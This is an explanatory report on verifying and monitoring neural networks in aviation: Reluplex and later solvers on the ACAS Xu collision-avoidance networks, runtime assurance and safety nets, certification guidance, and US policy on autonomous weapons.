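ACAS Xu tracks another aircraft, the intruder, and advises its own aircraft whether to turn. It looks up this advice in a table that its designers calculated in advance. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the full table fills hundreds of gigabytes. Even after engineers thinned it by a factor of about 180, it takes up more than 2 GB, while GE Aerospace's latest flight management computers have 512 MB of memory.

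The neural networks that imitate the table are far smaller. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a prototype with 45 networks that together need less than 3 MB. The system uses seven quantities: the intruder's distance, direction and relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. There is one network for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and the nine values the designers chose for the time. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs.

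Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers and outputs a score for each of five advisories. These are "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. The system gives the advisory with the lowest score.

### What a property looks like

A property combines a range of inputs with a condition on the outputs. The third of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked concerns an intruder straight ahead and closing fast:

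- The distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet.
- The intruder is within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead.
- Its relative heading is at least 3.10 radians, which is almost head-on.
- The aircraft itself flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more.

In all such cases, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. The solver searches this range for a counterexample, an input for which "clear of conflict" does have the lowest score. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. If the solver shows that none exists, the property holds throughout the range.

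### How Reluplex works

A ReLU neuron is either active, when it passes on its weighted sum, or inactive, when it outputs zero. If every neuron's state were known, the network would reduce to linear equations. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, could then quickly determine whether a counterexample exists. But each neuron whose state is unknown doubles the number of cases, so 300 such neurons could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases.

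The faulty altitude network from the first section shows this on a small scale. One sensible property to check is that the gap it outputs is never negative when both altitudes are between zero and 10,000 feet. If h₃ is inactive, the output is h₁ + h₂, which cannot be negative, so the solver can discard that case. If h₃ is active and *a* is at least *b*, the output is (a − b) − 5(a + b − 10), or 50 − 4a − 6b. The solver searches for altitudes that make this negative, such as the 8,000 and 7,000 feet in the earlier example. In the correct network, h₃ has a weight of zero, so the output is always h₁ + h₂ and the property can be proved without splitting into cases.

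Reluplex saves work in a similar way, by splitting only when it has to:

1. It treats each neuron's value before and after the ReLU as two separate variables, which may disagree at first.
2. It uses the simplex method to find values that satisfy all the linear equations and limits.
3. It picks a neuron whose two values disagree and corrects one of them. This may violate another limit, which the simplex method then repairs.
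4. If it has to correct the same neuron five times, it splits the problem into an active case and an inactive one.
5. Throughout the search, it narrows the range of each variable. A neuron whose weighted sum can no longer be negative must be active and needs no split.

Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about 10 percent of the neurons, the narrower ranges settled all the others. They also ran general-purpose solvers on eight simple problems with a four-hour limit. The best solver solved three, while Reluplex solved all eight in at most 93 seconds each.

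### What Reluplex found

| Property | Networks checked | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the "clear of conflict" score stays below a limit | 45 | held on 41, no answer on 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice | 36 | failed on 35, held on 1 | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | held | 8 hours |
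| 4. Slower intruder ahead, moving away: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | held | 3 hours |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | held | 5 hours |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | held | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | no answer | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | failed | 11 hours |
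| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | held | 28 hours |
| 10. Intruder far away, in a different network: "clear of conflict" | 1 | held | 6 hours |

The counterexample to property 8 was a real error, because the network's advice differed from the table's. Simulations had already revealed this discrepancy, and the team planned to retrain the network. The 35 failures of property 2 turned out to be acceptable because the requirement was wrong. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice, so an aircraft that is already turning may receive advice to continue even when the intruder is far away.

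### Why the problem is NP-complete

A claimed counterexample is easy to check, but finding one can be extremely hard. Katz and colleagues show that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, so a method that was fast for every network would also solve a large family of other hard problems quickly. No such method is known.

Their argument turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". With 1 for true and 0 for false, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes:

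1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

This equals 1 if at least one term is true and 0 otherwise. The network adds up these values, and the solver must determine whether the total can equal the number of clauses. If it can, the puzzle has a solution.

One step in the published proof needs a repair, but the conclusion holds once it is made. A network accepts fractions as well as 0 and 1, and setting every input to one half would satisfy any list of three-term clauses. Katz and colleagues add a check to exclude fractions, but as written it accepts one half. Requiring x − max(0, 2x − 1) to equal zero for every input x fixes this, because between 0 and 1 the expression is zero only when x is 0 or 1.

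NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many practical problems are much easier.

### Solvers in 2026

The leading solvers now calculate the range of values that each neuron can take, layer by layer. If the range of outputs contains no violation, the proof is complete. Otherwise the solver divides the inputs or splits a neuron and calculates the ranges again. Graphics processors handle many of these cases at once. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) continues work on the older approach by adapting Reluplex to convolutional networks.

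*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 solvers. The ACAS Xu benchmark now has 186 problems, because it applies the first four properties to all 45 networks. Three solvers settled every problem within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. The property held in 139 problems and failed in 47. The published results appear to be listed in the order of the properties. If so, property 7, on which Reluplex ran out of time, is false, and the winning solver, α,β-CROWN, found a counterexample in 0.4 seconds.

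| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Inputs | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 62% |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 89% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 100% |

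α,β-CROWN solved 94 percent of 3,373 problems across the main track. This rate doesn't predict how often a proof attempt would succeed in practice, partly because several image benchmarks exclude the easiest cases. Another solver, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. Readers should treat that result with some caution because the benchmark contains few known counterexamples that could expose a false claim, and ACT gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers elsewhere.

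The difficulty of formally verifying a neural network depends on the network's type and the range of inputs covered, as well as the network's size. Levy and Perl write that verification becomes intractable beyond a few thousand neurons. The VGG-16 result shows that this is not a general limit, but each of its 18 problems concerns changes to a single image, in some cases to a single pixel. Property 7 of ACAS Xu, by contrast, covers a network's entire input range.

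Levy and Perl also object that solvers need the network's weights. This hinders outsiders who want to check a proprietary model, but not a manufacturer certifying its own. Calculating what share of inputs violates a property would be more useful for a safety analysis than a yes-or-no answer, but it is harder. In a comparison Levy and Perl cite, an exact method took hours on the ACAS Xu networks and timed out after 24 hours on slightly larger ones.

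### Proofs about the whole control loop

The ten properties concern single pieces of advice. A sequence of reasonable-looking advice could still lead to a collision, and Katz and colleagues left it to later work to show that following the advice avoids collisions.

Reachability analysis can prove that a network's advice will prevent a collision between two aircraft from a given set of starting positions. The solver works out all the advice the network could give anywhere in that set and moves both aircraft forward one step under each. It repeats this until the encounter ends. If none of the resulting sets overlaps the collision zone, every starting position is safe. To keep the calculation manageable, the solver encloses each set in a simple shape that also contains some unreachable positions. This excess can grow at every step, so the solver may fail to prove that a safe system is safe.

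Christensen and colleagues report that earlier researchers produced such proofs for HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source versions of the horizontal and vertical systems. HCAS fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second, so a proof about it covers far fewer encounters than ACAS Xu would face. They also cite a comparison of several methods for air-to-air collision avoidance, in which no tool was both scalable and complete, meaning able to settle every case.

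Another approach requires checking only one step. Engineers define a set of safe states and use the solver to prove that one step from any state in the set ends in the set. A system that starts in the set then stays there for any number of steps. One competition benchmark combines the controller, a model of the vehicle's motion and the definition of the safe set into a single network with two to six inputs. Three solvers settled all 12 problems, and the property held in half of them.

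A related benchmark concerns the stability of a simulated quadrotor drone. The solver has to prove that an energy-like quantity falls as the controller acts, which brings the drone back to a steady state. Two solvers settled all 80 problems. However, the benchmark replaces the physics with a second neural network trained to approximate the drone's motion, so the proof applies to a real drone only as far as that approximation is accurate.

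### What a proof leaves open

A proof covers only the behavior its properties specify. Property 3 covers about one part in 40 million of a network's input range, although that part is particularly dangerous. A property can also be too weak. A useless altitude network that always output zero would still satisfy the requirement that the gap is never negative.

Engineers usually cannot specify the property they want to prove about camera images, because no formula over pixel values defines a runway. They instead prove that small changes to a labeled image do not change the network's answer. In one benchmark of indoor scenes, these changes include camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimeter. The best solvers settled 99 of the benchmark's 100 problems, but a pilot also needs to know how the network handles haze and glare.

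Researchers found a partial solution for a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. They attached a second network that generates the camera image from the aircraft's position, its heading, and two numbers representing other variation in the image. The combined network has only four inputs, and nine solvers settled all 60 problems about it. The proofs cover only images the second network can generate, so someone still has to show that real images are similar enough to these.

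Rounding errors are another source of doubt. Reluplex uses rounded numbers for speed, checks the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrects it if it exceeds one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct result. They reported that property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks, while the 2026 results appear to show 34 failures on the same networks. Rounding or small differences in how the inputs were encoded may explain the difference.

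The aircraft's computer may also round differently from the solver. Ladner and colleagues note that a counterexample very close to the limit can appear or disappear depending on the software that runs the network. A developer could allow for this by proving the property with a margin. If conversion changes each ACAS Xu score by at most *ε*, the proof must show that the right advice's score beats every other score by more than 2*ε*. The bound *ε* must hold for every input, but Valot and colleagues checked their tolerance only on samples.

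Solvers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 gave at least one incorrect or unsupported answer in the main track, including α,β-CROWN, which gave one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool. A false claim that a property holds is hard to spot, so the organizers want solvers to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check.

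### How regulators would credit a proof

Under DO-333, the formal-methods supplement to DO-178C, the proof method must never accept a false property as true, and the applicant must justify its assumptions. The applicant would have to account for rounding errors and either show that the solver is trustworthy or check its output independently. The applicant would also still have to run some tests on the aircraft's computer. The proof would connect a requirement directly to the network's behavior, without anyone having to interpret the weights. It would not show that the network does nothing beyond what the requirement specifies, which traceability is meant to help establish for ordinary code.

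Under EASA's guidance, a proof could count toward the objectives for stability, robustness and meeting requirements. Christensen and colleagues argue that statistical testing alone cannot satisfy these objectives, because no finite test set covers a large input space. This reading seems too strict, since EASA's own landing example relies mainly on tests. Christensen and colleagues also point out that researchers have proved selected properties of the collision-avoidance networks but not full agreement with the table, so they favor a safety net, a smaller table that corrects the networks' known errors.

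The benchmark on the remaining life of aircraft parts is probably closer to what an applicant could submit today. Collins Aerospace designed it to resemble a future avionics function. The properties to be checked include rules that engineers can write down, such as an expected range of remaining life for given sensor readings. Seven solvers settled all 62 problems.

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, an FAA-sponsored report of June 2026, concludes that methods for assuring and certifying AI must advance significantly before they can support its use in safety-critical systems. It recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI, better ways to manage uncertainty in the models, and more research on real-time monitoring and on how people work with AI. The research behind the report predates the latest solvers,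 but most of its recommendations would still be needed with faster solvers.

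## Can a monitor and a simpler backup make an unproven controller acceptable?

A developer who cannot prove that a network always behaves safely can limit what happens when it doesn't. In runtime assurance, a trusted monitor checks an untrusted controller during flight and switches to a simpler backup while recovery is still possible. The safety argument then depends mainly on the monitor and the backup, which engineers can usually verify by conventional methods.

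The F-16 fighter has carried such a system since 2014, with the pilot as the untrusted controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out in a hard turn in May 2016. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, and Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

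### Switching while recovery is still possible

The monitor cannot wait until the aircraft breaks a safety limit, because by then the backup may have no room to act. It has to keep the aircraft in states from which the backup can still recover. Let *A* be the set of states that break no limit. Let φ(t; x) be the state the aircraft reaches if the backup takes over in state *x* and flies for *t* seconds. The set of recoverable states is:

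R = {x : φ(t; x) is in A for every t ≥ 0}

*Certified Control* (2021), a paper on autonomous vehicles, calls this the recovery region and uses its boundary as the switching condition.

Suppose a neural network is flying a drone at 20 meters per second toward the edge of its permitted airspace, and the backup can brake at 5 m/s². Stopping takes v²/(2 × 5) meters, or 40 meters at this speed. At 30 meters from the edge, the drone has broken no rule, but the backup can no longer stop it in time. Delays mean the switch must begin even farther from the edge. If detecting the problem and switching take half a second, and the network can accelerate the drone toward the edge at 5 m/s² during that time, the monitor has to act about 61 meters from the edge.

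Hobbs and colleagues describe an algorithm that repeats these steps throughout the flight:

1. The network proposes a command.
2. The monitor calculates the state that this command would produce one step later.
3. From that state, it simulates the backup until the aircraft reaches a condition it can hold safely, such as a hover for a drone or a circling pattern for an airplane.
4. If the simulated flight breaks no limit, the network's command goes through.
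5. Otherwise the backup takes over.

If the aircraft starts in a recoverable state, it stays in one, because the monitor accepts only commands that lead to another recoverable state. This holds however badly the network was trained, but it depends on an accurate model of the aircraft's motion and accurate measurements of its position and speed. A tailwind could lengthen the drone's stopping distance, for example, so designers add a buffer or simulate a range of outcomes.

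The backup can also be hard to verify in advance, as long as the monitor checks each of its plans before the aircraft follows it. If the backup fails to produce a new safe plan, the aircraft follows the last one that passed. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) uses such checks to prevent collisions in modeled groups of F-16s, even though the neural networks flying them sometimes give unsafe commands.

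### From Simplex to ASTM F3269

Engineers call this design the Simplex architecture, which is unrelated to the simplex method that Reluplex uses. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the name to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues on upgrading control systems safely. In 2001 Sha applied the design to aerospace and described it as using "simplicity to control complexity."

The standards body ASTM published a version for drones in 2017. The current edition is F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). In the design it describes, four trusted components surround the untrusted part, which the standard calls the complex function.

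| Component | Job | Equivalent in Auto GCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function (untrusted) | does the main task | the pilot |
| Input manager | checks incoming data for errors and inconsistencies | checks on navigation and other sensor data |
| Safety monitor | detects danger and decides who has control | comparison of the predicted recovery path with the terrain |
| Switch | passes on the chosen output | transfer of control to the recovery maneuver and back |
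| Recovery function | keeps the aircraft safe | wings level, then a 5g pull-up |

A person can also fill the recovery role, as safety pilots do on experimental aircraft such as the US Air Force's X-62A.

The designer sets bounds that the aircraft must never cross and a tighter threshold at which the monitor acts. In the drone example, the bound is the edge of the airspace and the threshold is 61 meters inside it. The designer also has to check that, wherever the untrusted controller will operate, a monitor can detect misbehavior and a backup can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designer has to add it or prohibit operation there.

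An aircraft may need several monitors, and their backups can conflict. For instance, avoiding the ground might mean leaving the permitted airspace. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the standard requires a clear order of priority but leaves the method to the designer, and they call for more research.

### How often the monitor may miss

Suppose a network makes a dangerous output once per 1,000 flight hours, and the resulting failure would be hazardous, with a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour. If the monitor misses a fraction *m* of these outputs, then:

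10⁻³ × m ≤ 10⁻⁷, which gives m ≤ 10⁻⁴

The monitor must therefore miss no more than one dangerous output in 10,000. To show this with 95 percent confidence, testers need about 30,000 independent challenges (ln(20)/10⁻⁴) without a miss.

If testers waited for the network to make 30,000 errors in normal flight, the test would take 30 million hours, as long as testing the whole system directly against the hazardous limit. Runtime assurance saves time only because testers can provoke the errors, for example by feeding dangerous commands into a simulator. At one minute each, 30,000 of these challenges take 500 hours. But the provoked errors have to resemble the network's real ones, because a monitor that catches every sudden turn might still miss a slow drift.

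The calculation also assumes that the backup always works. If it sometimes fails, missed detections and failed recoveries together must stay below one in 10,000, so testers should run each challenge until the aircraft has recovered. Hobbs and colleagues put the reliability of Auto GCAS at 98 percent. If this means that one rescue in 50 fails, the system is still a great help to pilots who rarely need rescuing, but its failure rate would be 200 times the limit for the network in this example.

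ASTM claims that the architecture lets companies upgrade the untrusted function after certification with little further approval work. The claim is reasonable if engineers have verified the monitor for every possible command. But if the evidence is a set of 30,000 challenges, a retrained network may make different errors, and testers would probably have to repeat at least some of the testing.

### Safety nets: a table of known errors

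When a network imitates a known table, developers can find its errors in advance and store the corrections. Christensen and colleagues call this a safety net. Before each advisory, a check module looks up the current situation in a table of the network's known errors. If the situation is listed, the module gives the stored correction. Otherwise, it uses the network. Unlike Simplex, this design has no backup controller and does not predict the aircraft's path.

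Researchers built safety nets for HCAS and VCAS, two simplified collision-avoidance systems. They ran every trained network on every point of a grid of possible encounters and recorded each output that differed from the original table.

| | HCAS (turns) | VCAS (climbs and descents) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in total | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Average share the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
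| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the error tables | 1.5 MiB | 221 MiB |
| Total size | 4.8 MiB | 223 MiB |

A few poor networks probably pull down the VCAS average, since the paper reports a much lower median error rate for VCAS than for HCAS. Either way, the combined system matches the original table at every grid point. Both safety nets would fit in the memory of a current flight management computer. On a desktop computer they produce a result in less than a tenth of a millisecond, while the collision-avoidance system requires only about one result per second.

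Christensen and colleagues argue that this certainly satisfies EASA's generalization objective, because the developer has checked every valid grid point. Even a poor network would pass, but it would need a larger error table. They used the same data for training and testing, although EASA asks for separate datasets, which is defensible here because the networks only have to memorize a known table. The mapping to EASA's objectives is the researchers' own, not an EASA finding.

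The networks seem unnecessary for HCAS and VCAS. A safety net outputs only the advisory, which fits in one byte, so a plain table could store one byte for each grid point. That table would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the safety nets take. The paper reports large memory savings because its baseline is the 4 GiB needed for ACAS X, which covers far more situations.

Compression would matter more at full scale, but the error tables would also grow. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a grid for the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion points for each network, compared with 54,000 in HCAS. At the same error rate as HCAS, 40 networks would produce about 170 million errors. Storing them would take more than 2 GB even at 13 bytes each, the paper's estimate for a compact HCAS format. The researchers present their results as a demonstration of the method and expect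 a production version to be much larger.

The method does not apply to camera images, because it requires a manageable number of possible inputs and a known right answer for each. Its guarantee covers only the grid points. In flight, the system rounds each situation to the nearest point, and in HCAS the angles are 9 degrees apart. For an earlier safety net, from 2021, proof tools checked 304,000 continuous regions instead of single points, but only for fixed speeds and a single time to conflict. Developers would also have to repeat the check after converting the network for the aircraft.

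### A lower assurance level for the network

F3269 lets a designer use a function that has not gone through accepted design assurance, but the trusted components that bound it must go through that assurance instead. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that if the function would normally need Level A, those components need Level A. According to Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), the network may still behave unexpectedly, but the architecture keeps that behavior from affecting safety.

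The network's quality still matters. Hobbs and colleagues warn that runtime assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller. If the network in the earlier example produced a dangerous output every hour, the monitor would have to catch all but one in ten million of these outputs.

Neither the FAA nor EASA has generally accepted the architecture as a way to certify an unproven network. When ASTM wrote the 2021 edition, there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial drones with such functions. An FAA software specialist contributed one of the standard's examples, an autopilot that keeps learning in flight, with the pilot as a second backup. But the FAA's 2024 roadmap still treats runtime assurance for AI as a research topic and lists three questions to answer:

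- Did engineers design the evaluation model correctly?
- If the backup can guarantee safety, why is it not the primary system?
- How confident can anyone be in that guarantee?

The usual reason for not relying on the backup alone is that it is safe but cannot do the job. Auto GCAS, for example, can pull an aircraft out of a dive but cannot fly a mission. Hobbs and colleagues advise against using runtime assurance if a simple controller can meet the requirements.

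EASA bans applicants from using one part of a learned component to justify a lower assurance level for another part. If the monitor is outside the component, an applicant could try to keep the network at Level C and develop the monitor and backup to Level B, but it is unclear whether EASA would agree.

The case is easier to make for drones in Europe's "specific" category, where the requirements depend on the mission's risk. The German Aerospace Center studied a cargo drone that flies over unpopulated areas. If the drone leaves its approved area, a monitor ends the flight before the drone can reach people. The monitor needs the drone's position but no information about the controller.

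### Perception without a safe backup

A controller that steers a vehicle often has an obvious backup, such as braking or climbing. A network that locates a runway in a camera image is harder to back up, because a simpler program that did this equally well would make the network unnecessary.

However, the backup can do a different task from the controller. A landing aid can turn off its guidance, and the pilot can abandon the approach. This works if the aircraft has enough fuel and a clear path, and if the monitor notices the error in time. For a landing aid, the monitor could compare the network's result with a satellite position and a database of runways. A network that looks for other aircraft is harder to monitor, because when it misses one there is no output to check. A lack of reference answers to compare outputs with also limits the monitoring of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose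 AI models.

Some researchers apply Simplex to perception. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes a version in which the learned and safety components cooperate. Such a design still needs a second source of information good enough to reveal the network's dangerous errors.

### Shared causes of failure

A monitor is less useful if it fails in the same conditions as the network. Suppose 1 percent of the network's dangerous outputs occur in glare that also blinds the monitor. The monitor then misses at least 1 percent of them, and the system fails at least 100 times as often as the limit allows.

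Since copies of a learned component share its faults, *Synergistic Simplex* recommends combining different algorithms or types of sensor. F3269's input manager can also compare independent measurements with a model of how the aircraft moves, which may expose a faulty sensor. Different sensors can still fail together in heavy rain. Butler and Finelli's objection to assuming independence is less severe here, because testers can measure a miss rate of one in 10,000. Their tests have to include glare and rain as often as these conditions accompany the network's real errors.

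### Needless switching

A cautious monitor will sometimes take over when nothing is wrong. If it does so once every ten hours and the network produces a dangerous output once every 1,000 hours, about 99 percent of the takeovers are unnecessary. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up by Auto GCAS would probably lead pilots to turn it off.

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots flew toward the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the designers classed an automatic recovery as a nuisance unless it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. Waiting that long reduces nuisance recoveries but leaves little margin for error.

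A better backup makes more states recoverable, so it can reduce needless switching without reducing the safety margin. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) let a mobile robot choose among several backups according to the situation. The robot stayed safe when they injected faults and when a controller trained by imitation was driving it.

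Control can also pass rapidly back and forth between the controller and the backup near the boundary, which engineers call chatter. Auto GCAS avoids this by keeping control until the path is clear. Another option is a filter that changes each command only as much as safety requires. Hobbs and colleagues say such filters eliminate chatter, while Jäger and colleagues say they introduce it, so the result probably depends on the implementation.

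A needless takeover can itself be dangerous, so the requirements for Auto GCAS prohibit automatic recovery during landing and aerial refueling. An unproven controller operating in those phases would need some other safeguard.

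## What does US policy require before an autonomous weapon is fielded?

Senior officials normally have to approve a US military weapon that can choose its own targets twice, once before full development and again before it is fielded. This rule is in Department of Defense (DoD) Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). DoD, which government documents have called the Department of War since September 2025, issued the first version in 2012. President Trump ordered a new one in June 2026, but as of December 5 DoD is not known to have published it, so developers still have to work from the 2023 text.

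### Who selects the target

The directive defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator." A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The category depends on who selects the target, not on how the software works. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of Harpy, an Israeli drone that could find and attack enemy radars in the early 1990s and arguably counts as autonomous. A missile is not autonomous under this definition if it uses the latest neural network only to follow a target its operator has chosen.

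Suppose a drone circles over an area and uses a neural network to look for enemy radars. The same network could be part of a weapon in any of these categories:

| How the weapon works | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| The operator picks one radar, and the drone homes in on it | semi-autonomous | no |
| The drone finds radars, and the operator approves each attack | semi-autonomous | no |
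| The drone finds and attacks radars while an operator watches and can stop it | operator-supervised autonomous | yes |
| The drone finds and attacks radars with nobody watching | autonomous | yes |
| A similar system on a crewed ship shoots down incoming missiles, and an operator can stop it | operator-supervised autonomous | no, because it defends people against a sudden attack |

Whether a semi-autonomous weapon needs senior review depends on how DoD intends to use it, not on what it can do. Just Security cites Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, although in practice an operator makes the final decision to attack. A weapon like this can skip the review if DoD doesn't intend it to act autonomously in any of its modes. Commanders need approval to use it autonomously, but if the change takes only a software setting, this safeguard depends on people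 following the rules.

It is also unclear how broad a "specific target group" can be, according to Just Security. The directive partly answers this by counting a particular formation of tanks as a group but excluding a general class of targets or a model of tank. Just Security also describes a harder case, in which a swarm of drones is sent to attack a formation that scatters before they arrive. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is doubtful that an operator selected those targets.

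### Appropriate human judgment

The directive's best-known requirement is that a weapon's design must allow the people who command and operate it to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment." DoD does not define "appropriate." The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 government paper that calls it a flexible term, because the right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of one weapon. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding when, where and why to launch the drone, even if nobody controls it manually or approves each attack.

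The directive does not require a human operator to be in the loop, and the Congressional Research Service states that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official says that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop," which may describe current practice.

The design requirements are more concrete. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request more input from an operator. Its controls must show trained operators what the weapon is doing and how to switch functions on and off. Engineers can test much of this by conventional methods. For example, a runtime monitor with a map could keep the radar-hunting drone inside its search area even if nobody can prove how its network behaves, but the monitor could not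 check whether the object below is a radar.

### Testing against an opponent

DoD requires testing both during development and under realistic operational conditions. The tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected against opponents who adapt to it. Testers must also analyze "unanticipated emergent behavior," which is similar to the unintended behavior that concerns civil regulators.

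An opponent makes test results harder to interpret. The statistical methods in civil aviation assume that conditions occur about as often in service as in the tests. For example, the drone's network might mistake a civilian truck for a radar in only one test scene out of 10,000, when the truck carries metal objects in a certain arrangement. An opponent who discovers this can put such objects on trucks wherever the drone flies, making the rare error common. In a June 2026 letter to the secretary of defense, US Senator Gallego (2026) warned that adversaries might deliberately trigger such incidents, since US forces could lose their bases or overflight rights if they killed an ally's civilians.

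The director of operational test and evaluation oversees the standards for realistic tests. For major programs and others the office oversees, the director also approves the test plans and judges whether the weapon has met the standards.

### Retesting after changes

Like civil regulators, DoD wants retrained networks tested again, but it also needs to change weapons quickly because opponents change their tactics. Before a weapon is fielded, tests must show that DoD can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behavior. If the weapon uses AI, tests must also confirm that its algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data."

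After the first round of operational testing, any further change must undergo appropriate tests to check that it has not weakened critical safety features. Testers look for new operating states (new values of the variables that describe the weapon's status) and test each one as the test director instructs. If a change affects how the weapon moves from one state to another, the whole system may need another round of operational tests.

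This approach suits software with distinct modes. The radar-hunting drone might have separate modes for searching, tracking and attacking. Retraining its network on new images adds no mode, but it can change which objects the drone attacks. The Congressional Research Service interprets the directive as requiring new tests when machine learning changes a system's operating state. For a retrained network, the general duty to test any change is probably the better safeguard, although test officials have to decide how much testing is appropriate.

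### The two senior reviews

Three officials conduct each review. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the review before formal development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the review before fielding. A working group supports the officials and includes members from the legal, testing and AI offices.

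| Subject | What officials verify before formal development | What they verify before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | the design allows for it | demonstrations show that the controls, training and doctrine allow for it |
| Limits on attacks | the weapon stays within the intended time and area, or else stops or asks for input | no separate item |
| Risk to people and objects that are not targets | the design and planned use take it into account | no separate item |
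| Safety and security | the design minimizes failures | protections are in place, and DoD monitors changes in conditions, data and use |
| Testing | plans are in place | tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions and shown that DoD can reprogram it quickly |
| AI | plans exist for following DoD's AI ethics principles | the weapon's use of AI will follow them |
| Law | a preliminary legal review is complete | the full legal review is complete |
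| Operators | no separate item | training is adequate, and the controls are easy to understand |

The ethics principles require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. DoD uses "traceable" differently than DO-178C does, to mean that the relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its methods and data.

A modified weapon needs two new reviews if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those that officials approved. DoD does not specify how large a difference must be to count as substantial. If a drone built to attack radars were retrained to recognize one more type of radar, the original approval might still cover it. Retraining it to attack trucks would almost certainly require new reviews, because trucks would be a new set of targets.

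### A policy decision without a numerical limit

The officials make a policy decision about a weapon rather than issue a technical certificate. Directive 3000.09 has no equivalent of civil aviation's limits on failure rates, such as 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Under the directive, DoD must reduce the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still meets its mission objectives, but it does not have to reach the lowest possible risk by never attacking.

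The under secretary for research and engineering oversees research priorities that include setting minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive contains no such thresholds. The same official oversees the writing of concrete, testable requirements for all "non-AI elements" of a weapon. The directive is less specific about the AI elements, including the learned component, which is the hardest part to specify. For these, it calls for testable requirements that put the ethics principles into practice, and separate guidance on testing.

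A single error-rate limit for all weapons would make little sense, because the same error rate is far more dangerous over a city than over an empty desert. Officials could set a limit for each weapon before testing begins, as Levy and Perl recommend for AI in general, but the directive does not require this. For system safety, the directive refers to Military Standard 882E, which grades hazards by severity and probability.

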